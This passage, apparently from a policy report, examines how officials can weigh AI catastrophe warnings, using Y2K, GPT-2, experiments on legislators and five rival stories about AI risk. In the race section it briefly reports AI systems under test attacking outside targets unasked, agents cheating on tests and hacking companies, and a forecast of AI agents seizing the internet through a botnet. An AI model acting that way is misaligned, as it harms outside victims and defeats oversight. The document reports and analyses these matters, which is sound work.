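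Good advice can still lead to a false alarm. If salting costs $1,000 and an icy road causes $6,000 of damage, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. When an adviser with perfect estimates warns of a chance just above that, nearly five in six of those warnings will be false alarms. If Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance of disaster were exactly right, the most likely outcome would still be no disaster.

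Stating the probability helps. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that forecasts with probabilities persuaded people to take the recommended action more often than flat instructions did. Past false alarms weakened the flat instructions more because they conveyed false certainty. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. An official who remembers this as "will" may count it as a failed prediction in 2030.

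Probabilities are also hard to test, because a single decade without a catastrophe can't refute a one in four estimate. There is no record of extinctions, so an official can only check how the same forecaster did on smaller questions.

### The Year 2000 problem

To save expensive memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. By the 1990s, engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies repaired their systems, and the date passed without a disaster. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion and reports that people remember the effort as an overreaction. The US Senate's special committee took the opposite view in the title of its final report, *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000).

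The quiet outcome hardly favours either view. Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was an even chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and that repairs would prevent it 90% of the time if the danger was real. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been real is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

It has fallen by three percentage points. The more a person trusted the repairs, the less they could learn from the silence.

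Places that made few Y2K repairs should be better evidence of whether the repairs were needed. Sceptics often cite Italy, which prepared late and had no disaster. But Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that there were more problems overseas than the press reported because many people were too embarrassed to mention them. Countries that did little could also have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Slate found that nobody in government, business or academia had seriously studied whether the money was well spent.

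Better evidence was available before 1 January 2000. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in March 1999, the Senate committee listed faults that had already turned up in medical devices, airport runway lighting, and water and electricity control systems. These faults showed that the date problem could make equipment malfunction, but not that whole networks would collapse, which the committee didn't predict. Internet Scout's notice of the report summarises its forecast as "a bump in the road" for Americans, with the worst effects abroad. The outcome therefore embarrassed people who had predicted collapse in the United States much more than it did the committee. An official who hears that "the Y2K predictions failed" should check which predictions the speaker means.

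### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a program called GPT-2 that could continue any piece of text. It released only a small version at first, saying people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Many journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

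As with Y2K, the predicted harm from GPT-2 didn't seem to arrive, but prevention is a less convincing explanation here. Two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the model in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and anyone could download the original from November. Withholding it could therefore have delayed a wave of deception by only a few months. OpenAI's defenders can say that the delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed. Stronger models did later produce plenty of spam and fake news, so the warning may have been right about the technology but too early for this model.

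OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 concerned fake text, so its failure is little evidence about superintelligence, although people sometimes use it to dismiss the AI catastrophe claim. It is some evidence about the people giving the warnings. Amodei worked at OpenAI then and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so an official weighing his forecasts today can reasonably consider that failure, along with whatever he has predicted correctly since.

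### Questions for any side

An official can put four questions to anyone who tells a causal story about AI. They go beyond the test for justified blame because they also apply to stories without a culprit. Here is how the two older warnings do:

| Question | Y2K warning, 1999 | GPT-2 warning, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mechanism? | Computers read "00" as 1900 and fail | Cheap, convincing text makes large-scale deception easy |
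| What evidence would count against it? | Systems keep working when testers set their clocks forward | The text fools few readers, or deception doesn't rise once anyone can get the model |
| Which other cause fits? | Consultants raised the alarm to sell repairs | OpenAI wanted publicity |
| Does the policy act on the stated cause? | Yes: engineers correct the dates | Only briefly: others can build a copy |

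The third question needs care because consultants profited from Y2K repairs even though the date fault was real. The official still has to look at the evidence for the mechanism.

People who dismiss a danger should also have to say what evidence would change their minds. Someone who calls the fear of AI extinction a panic should be able to name a test result or an incident that would worry them. If nothing would, their view is as hard to check as a prediction of catastrophe that gives no date.

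The last question is the easiest for a busy official to use because it requires no technical knowledge. A speaker might warn about a superintelligence that nobody can control and then ask for labels on chatbot-written articles, which wouldn't address that danger. Another might warn that China will overtake American companies and ask Congress to shield those companies from lawsuits. The official can then ask how much lawsuits are slowing them down.

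## Experiments on legislators and their staff

The evidence so far about victims, heroes and emotion comes from students, survey volunteers and voters. Researchers have also run experiments on legislators, mostly among the nearly 7,400 who serve in the 50 American states. Most emailed every office they could reach and recorded who opened the message or clicked a link. A few asked legislators what they believed, and one briefed them in person about real bills.

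### Emails about AI policy

In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices as part of an experiment. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report the results. Each email invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators and had one of three kinds of content:

- a narrative, with a link to the story
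- expert information, with a link to a fact sheet
- background on the think tank, with a link to its website (the control email)

Each of the three kinds came in two frames, one emphasising economic and geopolitical competition and the other ethics, which made six versions. Schiff and Schiff mention two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

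Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. Engagement was 28% higher for expert information than for the control email, and 34% higher for narratives. The two frames did equally well.

Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives are "just as effective" as expert information, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Suppose that each kind of content went to a third of the offices, about 2,430, and that 5% of the control group engaged. The increases would then bring engagement to 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for narratives. The margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 1.1 points in favour of expert information to 1.7 points in favour of narratives. That range is wide when the whole gain from expert information is only 1.4 points. To show that the two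 are equivalent, researchers would need to decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

The control email was also a weak baseline. It linked to the think tank's own website, while the other emails offered something to read about AI. Part of the increase may therefore have occurred only because offices prefer content to an introduction from an organisation they don't know.

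Both authors have described the result more strongly than the measurements allow. Their article for the London School of Economics calls narratives "at least as persuasive" as expert information. Schiff's doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), concludes that advocates can use narratives to influence legislators. But the experiment didn't measure what anyone believed before or after reading. A staff member who thinks talk of a race with China is overblown might click the link to see what the think tank claims.

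These stories are also very different from the AI catastrophe claim. Police had already arrested Williams, and a legislator could easily picture a state law on facial recognition. An email about extinction would describe an event without precedent, and the remedy might be beyond any one state's power. The article reports that ethical and economic messages were equally engaging regardless of party, but that was in 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) has since examined how partisan conflict enters AI policy.

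### Who tells the story

The think tank told Williams's story for him, but five trials on substance use suggest that a story can work differently when the person who lived it sends it. In *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement* (2024), researchers emailed fact sheets to US legislative policymakers and added a personal narrative to some of the emails. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least that large if the narrative had no effect.

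| Trial | Narrative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender's own experience of substance use | More clicks on the fact sheet than without a narrative (p = 0.049) |
| 2 | The sender's reasons for studying substance use | More clicks (p = 0.012) |
| 3 and 4 | Someone else's experience | Fewer opens, clicks and replies (p < 0.001 for each) |
| 5 | A person's experience, in an email from that person or from the fact sheet's author | More replies in both cases (p = 0.002 and p = 0.028), and more opens when the person wrote in their own name (p < 0.001) |

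The researchers conclude that engagement generally rose when senders told their own stories. The evidence that second-hand stories can do harm is stronger than the evidence that first-hand ones help. The five trials measured three outcomes each, which makes at least 15 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a result like trial 1's in about one comparison in 20. The losses in trials 3 and 4 are much harder to attribute to chance.

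Trial 5 doesn't quite fit the pattern, because replies went up when the fact sheet's author passed on someone else's story, whereas second-hand stories had reduced replies in the previous two trials. More replies also don't necessarily mean more support, since a reply can be a complaint. People decide whether to open an email before they read the story in it, so the differences in opens presumably came from something visible in the inbox, such as the sender's name or the subject line.

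Staff may judge a message partly by who promotes it. LaPira (2013), in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, had congressional staffers take part in a lobbying simulation on health policy. He varied whether the coalition promoting an issue was credible and whether it appealed to values or to evidence. Staffers gave higher priority to issues that credible coalitions promoted. Evidence raised an issue's priority only among staffers who used a noncompensatory strategy, in which one serious failing rules out an option whatever its other merits.

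If this carries over to AI, an engineer who writes to a legislator about why she quit her job may get more attention than a campaigner who writes about her.

### When the plain email did better

*Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change* (Loria, Pugel and colleagues, 2025) tested three techniques that advocates often use: appealing to norms (what other people do or approve of), emphasising numbers, and using emotional language. The four trials each had between 6,642 and 7,620 recipients and measured clicks on a climate fact sheet. In all four, the plain control message got more clicks than the messages that used these techniques.

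These trials are evidence against assuming that whatever moves the public will also move legislators, but they aren't direct evidence against narratives, because none of the emails told a story. Emotion had a fairly reliable effect in the research on frightening messages, but here emotional language did worse than plain text. Legislative staff may receive so many campaign emails that they recognise the style and stop reading. Or readers who found the key number in the email may have had less need to open the fact sheet, in which case fewer clicks wouldn't mean less interest.

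*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) measured several stages of engagement separately. In March 2021 a university researcher emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences. Some received national figures, some figures for their own state, and some their state's figures plus the cost to its public services. Subject lines for the last group mentioned the economic impact.

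| Version | Opened the email | Clicked through to the policy brief | Asked to consult the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The economic evidence seems to have led more people to open the email, but it had no detectable effect on clicks or on requests to consult the researcher. A second email two weeks later had similar results. If Purtle and colleagues had measured only opens, they could have reported a success.

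The extra opens came entirely from Democrats. Among them, 28.4% opened the version with costs, while 19.3% opened the version with national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% and 17.8%. This surprised the researchers because Republican legislators had valued economic evidence on these issues more than Democrats had in an earlier survey. Asking officials what kind of evidence they want may not reveal what they will read.

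Even the effect on opens is less certain than it would normally be with 6,509 recipients. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that people in the same legislature wouldn't compare different emails, which left only 50 units, and offices in the same state tend to behave alike. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect of the version with costs, compared with the national figures, stayed about the same, but the plausible range ran from nearly halving the odds of opening the email to more than doubling them. Emails with state figures may also have been opened less often than those with national figures simply because offices in the states that received them open fewer emails.

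### Briefs with stories and briefs with data

*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a review of trials, describes one published by Brownson and colleagues in 2011 that used four policy briefs about breast cancer screening. Two briefs focused on a story and two on data. In each pair, one brief gave state figures and the other gave local figures. The participants were legislators, legislative staff and administrators in the state's executive branch, and each received one brief by email.

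Each kind of brief came with each kind of figure, so researchers can separate the effect of the story from the effect of local information. One outcome was how understandable recipients found the brief, including whether its presentation was clear and attractive. This measure can help a writer choose a format, but a legislator who finds a brief clear may still vote against its proposal.

A more recent trial, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, compared four briefs about obesity: a standard version, one with a narrative, one with an emphasis on risk, and one with both. The 331 local policymakers who responded rated none of them significantly higher than the others. Across all versions, 87% agreed that the brief was understandable and 77% that it was believable, but only 42% said they were likely to use it. With about 83 people per version, the trial could easily have missed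 a small benefit from the narrative.

The participants also said what determines which issues they work on. Local data and constituents' opinions each scored 92%, and cost-effectiveness scored 89%. Policymakers who valued local data were far more likely to say they would use the brief. But people who care about data may be readier to use any brief, so this doesn't show that adding local data would persuade anyone. When Purtle and colleagues added local figures in their trial, engagement didn't rise.

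*Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes a "Saving Lives" brief with true stories about young people and a "Saving Dollars" brief with cost data and no stories. If policymakers preferred one, it would be unclear whether the reason was the stories or the focus on lives versus money.

### A story that backfired

The story of Alisha and Jason, the Denver parents who couldn't find affordable childcare, was more persuasive to the public than to legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested the story on state legislators in late 2019. The researchers emailed invitations to 7,387 legislators, followed up with eight reminders and three rounds of phone calls, and received 623 usable responses, about 8%.

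Legislators first said how far they supported three childcare policies, including subsidies for parents. They then read either the story, a plain argument for the same policies, a combination of the two, or nothing. Afterwards they used seven-point scales to answer questions about the policies, their beliefs and their intentions. The table shows the effect of the story in points. Asterisks mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

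| Outcome | Story compared with no message | Story compared with the plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27* | −0.31* |
| Intention to advocate for them | −0.36 | −0.24* |
| Beliefs in favour of public childcare | −0.30* | −0.37 |
| Beliefs against it | +0.42 | +0.49 |

Intention to advocate meant intending to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a briefing. The story did worse in every comparison in the table. Favourable beliefs declined by about 0.6 points more among Republicans. Combining the story with the plain argument did no better than the plain argument alone.

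These effects are small next to the gap between the parties, which was almost three points on support for the policies. The result for advocacy only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses about beliefs in advance. They also excluded people who spent less than 20 seconds on a message. People who received no message couldn't fail that test, so impatient legislators stayed in that group but were removed from the others. Comparing the story with the plain argument largely avoids this problem, and the differences in beliefs are still clear in that comparison.

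Winett and colleagues offer several explanations. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so participants may have been thinking of their own voting records. Legislators, unlike members of the public, must weigh a proposal against the rest of the budget. Legislators also use stories strategically, so they may be quicker to notice when someone else does.

Another possible reason is that a story about particular people gives the audience someone to blame. One of the opposing beliefs in the survey was that parents should take responsibility for planning and budgeting for the children they choose to have. A conservative legislator who reads that a couple has just had a second baby and can't afford childcare may apply that belief to them, whereas the plain argument has no couple to criticise. By the same reasoning, a story about an engineer who leaves an AI company in alarm might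 lead a legislator to think about the engineer's motives instead of the danger.

Winett and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in how the messages affected support for the policies. Purtle and colleagues, apparently describing the same experiment, inaccurately write that the narratives increased support among Democrats and reduced it among Republicans.

This result comes from only one story on one familiar issue, and an unfamiliar issue might produce a different response. Winett and colleagues suggest that where legislators are entrenched, advocates could instead tell their stories to constituents, who might then give their representatives political permission to change position.

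### Whether undecided officials are easier to move

The childcare experiment didn't report separate results for undecided officials, so it can't show how a story affects them. It did report results for fiscal moderates, but they already favoured the policies quite firmly. Their average support before reading anything was 5.71 out of 7, whereas undecided legislators would have been near 4.

Schiff and Schiff's results are a little more encouraging for reaching undecided officials. Offices in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI were significantly more likely to engage with narratives and expert information, perhaps because officials there had more to learn. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign experience with AI to states, so some other difference between the states may be responsible. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, which suggests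 that some uninformed officials are hard to reach because their offices don't have time to read the emails.

An official who doesn't specialise in a subject may also see little reason to act on it. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) showed Dutch and Swiss politicians fictional news reports and examined whether they would take political action. Both groups reacted more to negative coverage. Dutch politicians reacted to reports on issues they specialised in, while the Swiss were more likely to use reports that suited their party's profile. An official with no view on AI has no position to defend, but may leave the matter to a colleague before any story can persuade them.

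Political scientist Adam Zelizer avoided the problem of unread emails by meeting legislators in person. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in which he randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a southern legislature and preparing briefings on 16 real bills. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four randomly chosen bills.

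This produces about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and about 900 without, so a researcher can compare the same legislators' positions on bills they were briefed on and bills they weren't. The comparison doesn't depend on who was willing to meet him, because everyone who did is in both groups. The Niskanen Center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

Legislators can't study every bill in a session, so many of those Zelizer met were probably undecided about at least some of the 16 bills. His experiment is therefore closer than any of the email trials to what happens when an official hears about an unfamiliar policy. But he gave them research and didn't compare its effect with that of a story. He was also working for a group of their fellow legislators, which may have led them to trust him more than they would an outside campaigner.

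*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* examines whether expert information changes what legislators believe. Legislators had inaccurate and biased ideas of what policy proposals would cost. After they received expert research, their beliefs became more accurate and corresponded more closely to their positions on the proposals. They were largely similar to the public in how much they knew and learned.

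That similarity seems at odds with the childcare experiment, in which legislators responded worse than the public to the same story. The subject may explain the difference. An expert can estimate the cost of a bill, and a legislator who doesn't know the figure loses little by accepting it. Whether the state should pay for childcare is partly a question of values, and most legislators had already taken a side. The AI catastrophe claim resembles the cost estimate in that many officials have yet to take a side. But experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction, so an official can't settle the question by accepting one expert's figure.

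### From an opened email to a vote

Of the 6,509 legislators who received the first email about child abuse, only 1,220 opened it, 208 clicked through to the brief and 16 asked to talk to the researcher. If a good story had raised both clicks and requests to talk by 34%, the increase Schiff and Schiff found for narratives, it would have added about 71 clicks and five requests. Five more conversations could still be valuable to a campaign, especially if one was with a committee chair.

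Purtle and colleagues also point out that they don't know whether legislators or their staff opened the emails. A junior employee who clicks may never pass the information on. But if that employee writes the legislator's briefing notes, their click could matter more than a glance from the legislator.

The researchers also searched legislators' social media posts and newsletters for two months. Only 3.9% of legislators mentioned child abuse or harmful childhood experiences. The version with costs had no overall effect on whether they did, but its recipients were less likely than others to use the term "adverse childhood experiences".

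| Experiment | Did it test a story? | Outcome closest to a change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, on AI | Yes | Attending a webinar |
| *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement* | Yes | Replying to an email |
| Loria and colleagues, on climate | No | Clicking on a fact sheet |
| Purtle and colleagues, on child abuse | No | Mentioning the subject in public |
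| *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* | Yes | Saying they would use a brief |
| LaPira, on health lobbying | No | Giving an issue priority in a simulation |
| Winett and colleagues, on childcare | Yes | Intending to introduce a policy for debate |
| Zelizer, on pending bills | No | Taking a position on a real bill |

The experiments with stories mostly measured attention or opinions of a brief. In the one that measured beliefs and intentions, the story did worse than no message. Zelizer studied positions on real bills but didn't test stories. None of these experiments therefore establishes whether stories change legislators' votes.

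Testing a story's effect on votes would be difficult because legislators talk to one another. One who hears the story may repeat it to a colleague in the comparison group. If it persuades both, the two groups will vote alike, and the story will appear to have had no effect. Assigning whole legislatures to either hear the story or not would prevent this, but as Purtle and colleagues found, 50 states are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

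A campaign group like ControlAI could run a more modest test during its ordinary work by listing every parliamentarian it hopes to brief and choosing at random whom to approach first. Half of the briefings could use a story and half could present the same facts without one. Before approaching the remaining parliamentarians, the group could ask an independent researcher to survey everyone on the list, including those who had declined a meeting. Parliamentarians would still talk to each other, but the group would learn whether its briefings had changed anyone's mind and whether the story had helped.

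## The competing stories told about AI catastrophe

None of the experiments on legislators used a story about AI catastrophe, but in 2026 officials were hearing plenty of them. Most were versions of five causal stories:

| Story | What produces the harm | Culprit | Victims | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company race | Competition pushes companies to build systems that nobody can control | AI companies, or the pressure on them | Everyone | Slow down together, or ban superintelligence |
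| Regulatory capture | Exaggerated fear leads to rules that only big companies can afford | Leading AI companies and safety advocates | Startups and their customers | Fewer rules |
| Foreign race | One's own country slows down and a rival gets powerful AI first | The rival state, and people at home who want to slow down | The nation | Keep the lead |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction uses up attention that existing harms need | Companies and people who predict doom | People whom AI already harms | Regulate the systems in use now |
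| Delayed cures | Regulation holds back AI that would save lives | Regulators and safety campaigners | Patients | Let development continue |

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told three of these stories in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI could improve almost everything people care about, that some people warning against it would profit from regulation, and that the greatest risk was China getting ahead of the West.

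### Companies racing towards systems they cannot control

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly gets better at making better AI.

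Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A gains by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) analyses safety in similar terms and quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

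This version of the story hardly has a villain, because each company is responding sensibly to the others. Any catastrophe would be inadvertent, in Stone's terms, whereas Sanders blames the companies' owners. ControlAI's campaign statement doesn't accuse the companies either, and a member of the governing party can sign it without attacking anyone. In the text García Martínez quotes, ControlAI cites AI chief executives as witnesses to the danger, praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, and asks the British government to deliver regulation it has already promised.

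People who accept this story still disagree about the remedy. The July letter asks the US government only to support work on tools for slowing down, and Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, complains that opponents treat it as a demand to slow down now. ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited. A Future of Life Institute open letter calling for the same thing gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

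The best evidence for the story is that AI systems under test have attacked outside targets that nobody asked them to attack, and that Amodei reports similar, milder incidents at several companies, including his own. It is much less certain that such incidents will lead to catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings of catastrophe, this one has a date, so evaluators can check by September 2027 whether systems have that ability. But even that outcome would be far less severe than extinction, and his argument that AI could do worse relies on the expectation that damage will grow as AI becomes more powerful.

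Competition may also leave companies more choice than this account suggests. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, so perhaps it could also stop altogether. His best answer is that a company can make some sacrifices, but if it stopped, its rivals would carry on and the industry would lose a careful competitor. That answer depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which evaluators with access to several companies could help determine.

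He also explains why he didn't support a pause in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying, so an extra year or two would be useful. A sceptic will notice that he sees value in slowing down just as his company, Anthropic, reaches the front. Anthropic has also filed a confidential draft with US regulators for a possible sale of shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

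### Fear as a route to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. The best-known accusation of this in the AI debate followed an October 2025 essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*).

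David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

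A safety rule could plausibly favor large AI companies. If it costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on the rule, while a startup with $10 million spends half. The large company might gain overall if the rule drives enough small competitors out of business.

Sacks's version implies that Anthropic is stirring up fear it may not feel. Andreessen's 2023 version doesn't assume that anyone is insincere. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that benefited from bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made money by selling alcohol illegally. By this account, Clark could be sincere about AI risk and still help Anthropic's shareholders.

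Amodei's plan is some of the best evidence for this story. He wants leading companies to agree to limit how fast they progress, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals partly because established companies can use them to protect themselves. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies may need that assurance before they agree, but a company that wanted to keep its lead would say the same thing.

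The part of the accusation about startups is weaker. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few startups have to comply with them. Someone who agrees with Sacks could reply that legislators may lower the threshold, that other states may write different rules, and that large developers may pass their costs on to startups that use their models.

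Restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be better evidence of capture than reporting duties for the biggest companies, because many startups build on such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic didn't sign it. Willison quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", while warning that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

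Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was *principally* responsible for the state rules. To test this, an official would need to know whether the states would have legislated anyway. Sponsors of three state laws explained their own concerns in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), citing AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies. But they wrote this almost a year after Sacks's post, so it is weak evidence of what motivated the earlier bills.

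Sacks is a startup investor by profession, and he was speaking for an administration that wanted less regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, who said other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", runs a company that competes with them. The Next Web notes that Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the same day.

Safety campaigners make a similar accusation against the industry. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though they presumably also lobbied on tax, privacy and much else. As with the Y2K consultants, the money on either side doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

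### A rival country that won't slow down

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The story of a race between countries has the same structure as the story of a race between companies. People who fear the company race want all the players to stop, but the foreign race story is usually told to support the opposite policy, because those who fear that race think the other country will never stop.

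Amodei tells both stories. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He also wants measures against the theft of American models and unauthorised distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). All of these measures would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

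The people asking for a slower pace have themselves given strong support to the foreign race story. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress, and without such tools a government that slows down has to rely largely on trust that its rival will slow down too.

However, slowing down only means losing if the delay is longer than the lead. If American companies are 12 months ahead and Chinese companies keep going at the same speed, a 6-month delay for safety work would leave the Americans 6 months ahead, while an 18-month delay would put them 6 months behind. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", so his plan needs a long lead, chip restrictions that work, or Chinese cooperation. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. An official who hears that "any delay hands AI to China" can ask how long the lead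 is and how long the delay would be.

The calculation also changes if Chinese companies learn by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them down too. A defender of the story can reply that Chinese companies also do their own research, and that a company that catches up by copying can still overtake the leader.

It isn't clear what "winning" means, either. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first will just be the first to lose control of it. If control is possible, the first owner could dominate everyone else, and holding back while a less scrupulous rival went ahead would be a serious mistake. The foreign race story therefore assumes that people can control superintelligence, and the company race story depends on whether they can. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously may end up close to Amodei's position, with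 limits at home and chip controls abroad.

Chinese state media tell the story with the countries reversed. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Each government can use the other's version as evidence for its own. A Chinese official can cite American chip controls as proof of hostility, and an American official can cite the Global Times as proof that China won't cooperate. But the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible.

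### Extinction talk as a distraction

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who tell this story usually point to biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. Some add that talk of extinction suits technology companies. Companies also tell this story. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems.

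The harms are real, as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest shows. Officials have limited time, so it's reasonable to suspect that discussing extinction leaves them less time for other issues.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes the public less concerned about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

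Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows what the existential headlines changed. Asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant at the usual threshold after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses.

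| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made participants take existential risk somewhat more seriously, while their concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

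Only the last row gives the distraction story any support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). The third experiment didn't reproduce it. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's numbers, the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely.

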